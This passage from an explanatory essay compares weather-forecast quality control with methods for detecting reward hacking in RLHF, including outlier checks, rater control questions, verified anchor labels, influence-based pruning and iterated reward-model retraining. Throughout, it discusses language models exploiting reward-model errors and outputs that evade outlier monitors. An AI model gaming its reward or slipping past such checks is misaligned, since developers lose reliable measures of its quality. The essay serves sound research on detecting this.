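| Llama2-7B | 28.2% | 24.2% | 39.2% | 16.3% |
| Llama3-8B | 25.8% | 20.8% | 43.6% | 17.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 31.5% | 19.4% | 42.0% | 20.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.5% | 28.1% | 34.8% | 19.6% |

Adding the distance penalty to InfoRM gives a modest gain on helpfulness prompts and a clear one on harmlessness prompts, where InfoRM alone still left some exploits. Against a KL penalty on the same reward model, the distance penalty won by 34 to 46 percentage points on helpfulness prompts but only 4 to 6 on harmlessness prompts. GPT-4 judged both the wins and the exploits, so a mistake it consistently overlooks would affect both results.

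InfoRM without the penalty did less well in a separate comparison by Duan and colleagues. They trained two language models against their own version of it, and average accuracy on eight benchmarks stayed within half a percentage point of the starting models'. This comparison was not about the outlier rate, and a method can prevent exploits without improving benchmark results.

Miao and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for the penalty. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, subtracting the distance amounts to scoring each response with the least favourable weights consistent with the preference data. This protects against mistakes that come from having too little data, but not against a bias that all the raters share, which more data would not remove.

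Once the reward includes a penalty for distance from the original outputs, a low outlier rate is much weaker evidence that the outputs are sound, because training favours any response that scores highly and stays close to the originals, including exploits. The outlier rate is most informative when the language model trains against a different reward model and InfoRM only monitors the results. Using the rate to choose when to stop training also selects for low outlier rates, but less strongly, since a developer may compare a few dozen checkpoints, while training against the penalty adjusts the language model at every step.

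Deliberately chosen errors in weather data can be hard to detect. In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) detected them less than 3.1% of the time, even under theoretically ideal conditions.

### Unusual outputs and bad outputs

An outlier check can detect outputs that exploit a reward model only if those outputs fall outside the reference distribution in features the check measures, and only if training does not reward outputs for passing the check. Even then, the check shows only that an output is unusual.

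Comparing whole batches of responses can reveal an exploit that is not visible in any single response. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to favour apologies, which the language model exploited until training collapsed. A single apology is ordinary, and so is a single list. If 8% of responses are normally lists, a test that flags the most unusual 1% is unlikely to flag a response just for being a list. But in a batch of 100 responses, a developer would expect about 8 lists, with a standard deviation of 2.7, so 50 lists would be more than 15 standard deviations above the expected number.

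Neither kind of check shows whether a change in the outputs makes them worse. Users may actually prefer more lists, for example. Reinforcement learning is meant to change a language model's outputs, so a successful run should also move them away from the old ones. In Miao and colleagues' tests, normal responses stayed close to the original outputs after training, which suggests that their check does not flag ordinary improvements. It might still flag a language model that learned a better way to solve a problem.

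The proportion of false alarms also depends on how common exploits are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of outputs are exploits, and that the check flags 90% of them along with 20% of the sound outputs, which are new in some way. Only about one in five flagged outputs is then an exploit, so penalizing every flagged output would mostly discourage sound responses. Inspecting the flagged outputs would be more useful, provided the inspector has evidence of quality that does not come from the reward model, such as a test that a program must pass.

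## Checks that use evidence from outside the model being corrected

An outlier check cannot find an error that the data and the model share. Weather centres therefore also use evidence beyond a single observation's distance from the forecast, such as an instrument's record over months or the quality of the forecast that followed. Developers can do something similar with preference data, although there is less evidence that it works.

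### Monitoring a source over time

Lorenc remarks that it is surprisingly difficult to show that checking individual observations has a consistent and significant benefit. He thinks it is probably more important to monitor each instrument and processing step by collecting statistics on them, noticing when one stops performing as expected, and getting the cause corrected.

Averaging many innovations can reveal a fault too small to detect in a single reading. In the running example, innovations have a standard deviation of 2, so an instrument that always reads 1 too high looks normal on any given day. The average of 100 independent innovations has a standard deviation of 0.2, so the same offset is five standard deviations from zero. The forecast could instead be causing the offset, so Lorenc's list of requirements includes independent estimates of the same quantity. It also includes willpower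 and persistence, because the fault often lies with another organisation.

ECMWF runs an automatic system that warns of changes in the quality or availability of each type of data. Scientists then look for the cause and the likely effect on the analysis. The centre uses observations only once it judges their quality and impact satisfactory. Software can keep comparing a blacklisted station's reports with the forecast without assimilating them, so that staff can see when someone has repaired the instrument. *Using Data Assimilation Tools to Dissect GraphDOP* (Laloyaux, Alexe and colleagues, 2025) describes how centres test a whole type of instrument by withholding its data for a long period and comparing the resulting forecasts with the usual ones.

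For preference data, the counterpart is to track raters with control questions, which are pairs with a known correct label mixed with the ordinary pairs. Unlike an entrance test, control questions can detect a decline that begins after a rater starts work. Suppose a rater who normally gets 90% of them right falls to 70%. If one pair in twenty is a control, 1,000 labels from that rater include 50 controls. A rule that flags anyone with 12 or more mistakes on those controls would flag 86% of raters whose accuracy had fallen to 70%, and only 0.3% of those still at 90%.

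If most raters fail the same control question, the instructions are probably unclear or the supposedly correct label is wrong. Developers therefore have a reason to keep a suspended rater's labels on file, with the rater's identity, and only leave them out of training. They can then restore the labels if they later find that the rater was right.

It is hard to say how much removing raters improves a reward model. For HelpSteer2, the annotation company removed raters and also used other checks, so the effect of removal alone is unknown.

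Optimization weakens control questions by changing the pairs that raters see. A rater who is as careful as before may still make more mistakes once the language model produces more convincing wrong answers, as happened in the 2024 study of question answering. Controls made from older outputs would not detect this increase. Developers therefore need to keep adding controls from the current model's outputs, using pairs for which a test or an expert can establish the better response. They also need to disguise the controls, since raters whose pay depends on them have a reason to learn to recognise them.

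### Reference instruments that stay uncorrected

Many satellite instruments have systematic errors. Variational bias correction estimates them during the analysis by adding a few unknowns, such as a constant offset for each satellite channel, and adjusting these together with the state of the atmosphere. But a lasting difference between satellite and forecast may come from the forecast. McNally, Auligné and colleagues (2006) warn in *A variational approach to satellite bias correction* that correcting the observations for the forecast's share of the difference would reinforce the model's error.

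Leroy and Rodwell (2013) tested this by deliberately introducing errors into an assimilation system. When they altered the radiation calculation for one satellite channel, the system absorbed the change into that channel's correction, as it should. But it also absorbed the error they introduced by altering how the forecast model mixes air vertically, and this error entered the corrections for every type of data the system corrected.

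A single-variable system, which Eyre (2023) also uses to study bias correction, shows how this happens. Suppose the forecast is always 2 K too warm and has a variance of 3, and a satellite reading has a variance of 1. The correction removes the average difference between the satellite reading and the analysis. This moves the analysis, which changes the correction, and the cycle repeats until both settle. The table gives the final error of the analysis. The anchor in the last row is an unbiased instrument, also with a variance of 1, that the system does not correct.

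| Treatment | Satellite accurate | Satellite 3 K too warm |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.5 K | 2.75 K |
| Correction, no anchor | 2 K | 2 K |
| Correction and an anchor | 0.5 K | 0.5 K |

Without an anchor, the correction makes the satellite data match the forecast, whatever the satellite measured, and the analysis keeps the forecast's full error. When there is an anchor, such a correction would worsen the fit to it. NWP SAF, a European programme for the use of satellite data in forecasting, explains that the analysis automatically penalizes corrections that do this.

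Fowler (2025), in *The importance of the timing of anchor observations in 4D variational bias*, identifies radiosondes and radio occultation as the most important anchors. Radio occultation measures how the atmosphere bends signals from navigation satellites. Some centres also estimate the forecast model's bias explicitly. Francis (2023), in *The effective use of anchor observations in variational bias correction*, notes that this is technically difficult and also needs unbiased observations.

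An anchor must itself be accurate. ROM SAF, a European centre for radio occultation data, points out that radiosondes also have systematic errors and suggests that radio occultation could replace them as the reference. In the ozone hole case, the trusted ground station at the South Pole gave the wrong readings.

The counterpart in preference data is a small set of pairs whose labels the developer has verified without relying on the reward model or the ordinary raters, for example through expert review or by checking whether a program passes its tests. The human-verified labels of Liu and colleagues serve part of this purpose. The middle row of the table covers a developer who instead reverses every label that the reward model contradicts, so that the data agree with the model because the developer changed them.

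Verified labels could serve as anchors, as in an ocean-forecasting scheme. *Variational bias correction of satellite oceanographic measurements incorporating observations of the bias* treats the difference between a biased observation and an anchor as a direct measurement of the bias. With preference data, ordinary raters and experts would both label the same pairs. Suppose the raters choose the longer response in 60% of 500 pairs, and the experts in 50%. Chance would move the raters' figure by only about 2 percentage points, so the 10-point gap is strong evidence of length bias. The bias amounts to about 0.4 points of margin, which the developer could allow for in training.

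The same 500 pairs would be of little use against a rare exploit. If the exploit appears in 0.2% of random pairs, as in the earlier example, the developer should expect to see it once.

Anchors are also little help in regions that lack them. NWP SAF reports that corrections can drift to unrealistic values where observations are sparse and the model is strongly biased. ECMWF's model is prone to temperature errors more than 40 km up, so the centre assimilates the highest channel of one satellite instrument without any correction. Reinforcement learning creates regions without anchors by moving outputs away from the pairs that the developer verified.

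If a developer rewards the verified outcome directly, such as passing a set of tests, training favours any program that passes, including one that handles only the tested cases. Verified pairs stay informative for longer if the developer keeps them out of training and uses them only for measurement. Even then, using them to pick the best of many reward models is a mild form of selection, which makes them slightly less informative.

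### Judging data by the forecast that followed

A third way to judge an observation is to wait and see whether it improved the forecast. Hotta, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Proactive QC*, do this six hours later. For the time of the next analysis, the centre has two forecasts, one that started before the observations came in and one that started after. The next analysis stands in for the truth, and the change in squared error is

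(error after)² − (error before)² = (forecast after − forecast before) × (error after + error before)

The first factor on the right is the sum of the changes made by individual observations, so the total can be split into a share for each observation. For example, suppose one observation raised the forecast by 3 degrees and another lowered it by 1, taking it from 0 to 2, and the next analysis gives 0.5. Measured against that analysis, the error was −0.5 before the observations and 1.5 after, and these add up to 1. The first observation's share is 3 × 1 = 3, which is harmful, and the second's is −1 × 1 = −1, which is helpful. The shares total 2, which is the increase in the squared error, from 0.25 to 2.25.

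In a real system, the hard part is knowing how much each observation changed the forecast. Hotta and colleagues estimate this from 80 parallel forecasts. If temperatures at an observation's location vary together with pressures elsewhere six hours later, a change in one implies a change in the other. The share of observation i is

impact = dᵢ × [R⁻¹ Y Xᵀ C (e_after + e_before)]ᵢ ÷ (K − 1)

where d is the innovation, R holds the observation-error variances, and K is the number of parallel forecasts. Y and X contain the deviations of those forecasts from their mean, at the observations and six hours later, and C converts errors in wind, temperature and humidity into a common unit of energy. Because 80 forecasts produce some chance correlations, the software ignores links over long distances.

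The method, called Proactive Quality Control, has five steps:

1. Run the assimilation as usual, up to the next analysis.
2. Look for regions where the six-hour forecast was unusually poor.
3. Calculate the impact of each observation on those regions.
4. Select the harmful observations.
5. Repeat the earlier analysis without them.

Hotta and colleagues tried this on a reduced version of the US global system for early 2012. They found about 200 possible failures and tested the 20 with the largest estimated gain. In 18 of these, rejecting the harmful observations improved the next day's forecast. Local errors fell by more than 30% in seven cases, though the average error over a hemisphere fell by about 2% at most.

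The table shows the 24-hour forecast in one of the best cases. Most of the trouble came from winds that software derives from satellite images.

| Observations rejected | Number | Largest local improvement | Largest local worsening |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of the suspect types | 5,915 | 39% | 15% |
| Only the harmful ones | 3,326 | 48% | 4% |
| Only those one standard deviation worse than average | 616 | 26% | 2% |

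Once the harmful readings were removed, the remaining satellite winds became the most helpful type of data in the region, so blacklisting the source would have discarded good observations. But in one of the two failures, the error in one area grew by 81%.

Over the month, only 53% of observations improved the six-hour forecast, but the rest were not necessarily faulty. An accurate reading can make a forecast worse if the background is wrong in some related way, or if the reading's small random error happens to push the forecast in a bad direction. Averaging the impact of many observations from one source removes much of this luck. In slides for a NASA meeting, Chen reports that rejecting 16 of hundreds of satellite channels, each harmful on average, improved tropical forecasts by 1%.

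The cases also exaggerate the benefit, as Hotta and colleagues acknowledge. They picked unusually bad forecasts, which almost any change is likely to improve. A changed analysis can also produce a better forecast by compensating for an error in the model, without being closer to the truth.

Chen and Kalnay (2020), in *Proactive Quality Control*, ran a fairer test by applying the method at every analysis for a month instead of choosing bad cases. They measured errors against a separate, more detailed reconstruction that used many more observations. Forecast errors typically fell by 8–25% in the first 12 hours and by 3–14% after five days. For most of the ten-day range, a forecast was as accurate as an ordinary one with a lead time at least 12 hours shorter. Most of the gain came from rejecting the worst 10% of observations. Rejecting every harmful observation, about half of the total, improved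 forecasts little more than rejecting the worst 30%, but did not make them worse.

A forecaster cannot wait six hours before issuing a forecast, but Chen and Kalnay found that this limit hardly matters, because most of the benefit comes from earlier corrections that have already improved the background. They doubt that half of all observations are flawed, and suggest that part of the gain comes from indirectly using later observations to revise the earlier analysis.

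Both studies compare forecasts with the system's own next analysis, which includes new observations but also some of the system's errors. A station that has already pulled the analysis towards its own readings, like the one in Antarctica, would therefore tend to look helpful. *On methods for assessment of the influence and impact of observations* (2023) describes a version of the calculation that compares forecasts with later observations instead.

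### Pruning preference pairs by their influence

Influence functions ask much the same question about training data: would the model do better on trusted examples if it had never seen this one? The influence of training pair i on trusted pair j is

influence = −(gradient of the loss on j)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × (gradient of the loss on i)

A gradient gives the rate at which the loss on a pair changes with each parameter of the reward model. H contains the second derivatives of the total training loss, so H⁻¹ accounts for how strongly the rest of the data constrain each parameter. A positive influence means that giving pair i more weight would raise the loss on pair j, so pair i is harmful.

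If the reward model had only one parameter, the sign would depend on whether the two pairs push that parameter in the same direction. Whether the reward model's scores match the label would not affect the sign. In the earlier case, an overrated output had eight correct labels and two wrong ones, and a filter based on margins removed the eight. If a trusted pair showed the same flaw with the correct label, the eight would count as helpful and the two as harmful.

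Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, tested the method on about 8,500 pairs of short summaries. For a model with a billion parameters, H would have a billion rows and columns, so they trained only a small set of added weights, equal to 0.12% of the parameters, and solved a system of equations instead of inverting H. They averaged each training pair's influence over 100 validation pairs, dropped the most harmful pairs and retrained from the start.

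Dropping 10% of the data raised accuracy by 1.5%, which was not statistically significant, since chance alone moves accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points on 1,000 test pairs. The reward model was also given only the summaries, without the original posts, so it could not score them for accuracy. A method that leaves out H takes less compute, but it was about as good as random removal at finding harmful pairs. This suggests that H matters, but the experiment is too small to confirm it.

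The evidence used for this check is much weaker than in weather forecasting, where each new analysis brings in fresh measurements. The 100 validation pairs were a random sample with ordinary crowd labels. If the crowd favours long answers, a label that correctly favours a short one can count as harmful. Rare exploits would usually be missing from the sample. If 0.2% of pairs contain a certain kind of overrated response, a random sample of 100 pairs has an 82% chance of containing none.

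Fein and Aranguiz-Dias did not train a language model against the pruned reward model. Such training would reward outputs that exploit errors the validation pairs failed to expose, and pruning leaves those errors in place. A better validation set would consist of verified labels on high-scoring outputs from the current language model, and the developer would have to renew it as the model changed. Repeatedly pruning with the same 100 pairs would eventually overfit the reward model to them.

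### Collecting new data where the model is weakest

The checks so far use existing data, but a weather centre can also take extra measurements where it expects them to help most. In the running example, an observation with a variance of 1 reduces the background variance from 3 to 0.75, a reduction of 2.25. If the background variance is only 0.5, the same observation reduces it by 0.17.

*Sparse Sensor Placement for Reducing Forecast Errors in Ensemble Kalman Filtering* (2026) selects five extra sensor sites one by one to reduce the expected forecast error. In a simulation, where the true state is known, the sites' measured impact was consistent with that aim. *Preemptive Ensemble Forecast Sensitivity to Observations* (2026) adapts the impact calculation from the previous sections to additional observations.

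Copying this literally, by labelling the pairs for which the reward model's predicted preference is closest to 50%, would miss its confident mistakes. If it overrates a response by 5 points, it gives that response a 99.3% chance of being preferred to an equally good one, so the pair would never be chosen. It is better to label pairs from the current language model, because optimization has made the reward model's mistakes common there. Suppose again that the reward model overrates 0.1% of the starting model's responses by 5 points. Raters would see about two such responses in 1,000 pairs from the starting model, and about 260 in 1,000 pairs from the model after ideal training with β at 1.

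In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied what happens when a developer repeats this process. In each of four rounds, the language model answered 1,000 prompts twice, and a large reward model labelled the answers in place of human raters. A much smaller reward model learned from these labels, and the language model then trained against it.

In the first round, the true score, as measured by the large model, fell below zero once the language model had moved far from its starting point (a KL of about 200). By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at that distance. Training the reward model on the labels from all rounds worked best. Some of that advantage comes from having four times as much data, but using only the newest 1,000 pairs also kept the score from collapsing, so it matters where the labels come from.

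The language model also has to restart from the original model each round, which was the most reliable choice in Wolf and colleagues' experiments. When they continued from the previous round's model, it could not recover from earlier over-optimization, and its average true score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds.

In every round, the language model was optimized against the new reward model, whose scores began to diverge from the large model's again once the language model had moved beyond the outputs in the training data. The gains mostly flattened after three rounds, and some over-optimization remained after four. The test was favourable because the simulated raters were right by definition. If an exploit fools most human raters, training on new labels will raise the reward model's score for it.

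Fresh human labels are slow and expensive to collect, as Zhang and colleagues point out. Their rubric experiment uses excellent responses from stronger models instead, to show the reward model what lies beyond the current model's usual range. Adding 5,000 such responses to the training data of an ordinary reward model did not help, possibly because it learned superficial features of the stronger models' writing. A rubric leaves less room for this, since its score is the weighted share of explicit criteria that a response meets:

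score = sum of the weights of the criteria met ÷ sum of all weights

To refine a rubric, GPT-4.1 compares the two responses that currently score highest and writes criteria that separate them. In one example, two excellent answers about a patient with serious symptoms tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion requiring the response to call for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one of them did.

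The theorem in the same paper predicts that such distinctions among the best responses matter most, and the results mostly fit this prediction. HealthBench scores answers against criteria written by experts, so it provides some evidence from outside GPT-4.1. The finance column gives the trained model's win rate against a fixed opponent, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

| Basis of the rubrics | HealthBench score | Finance win rate |
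|---|---|---|
| The prompt alone | 0.300 | 37% |
| One pair of good responses | 0.291 | 39% |
| One pair of excellent responses | 0.316 | 42% |
| Four pairs of excellent responses | 0.335 | 49% |
| Four pairs from a more varied set | 0.351 | 50% |

Fine-tuning the language model on excellent responses gave 0.300 and 26%, so most of the rubrics produced better results from such responses than imitation did.

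In longer training runs, the HealthBench and finance benchmark scores rose and fell much as the win rates did. Even with the most refined rubrics, over-optimization appeared late in training. The rubrics stayed the same throughout each run, so the language model had time to find responses that met the criteria without being better.
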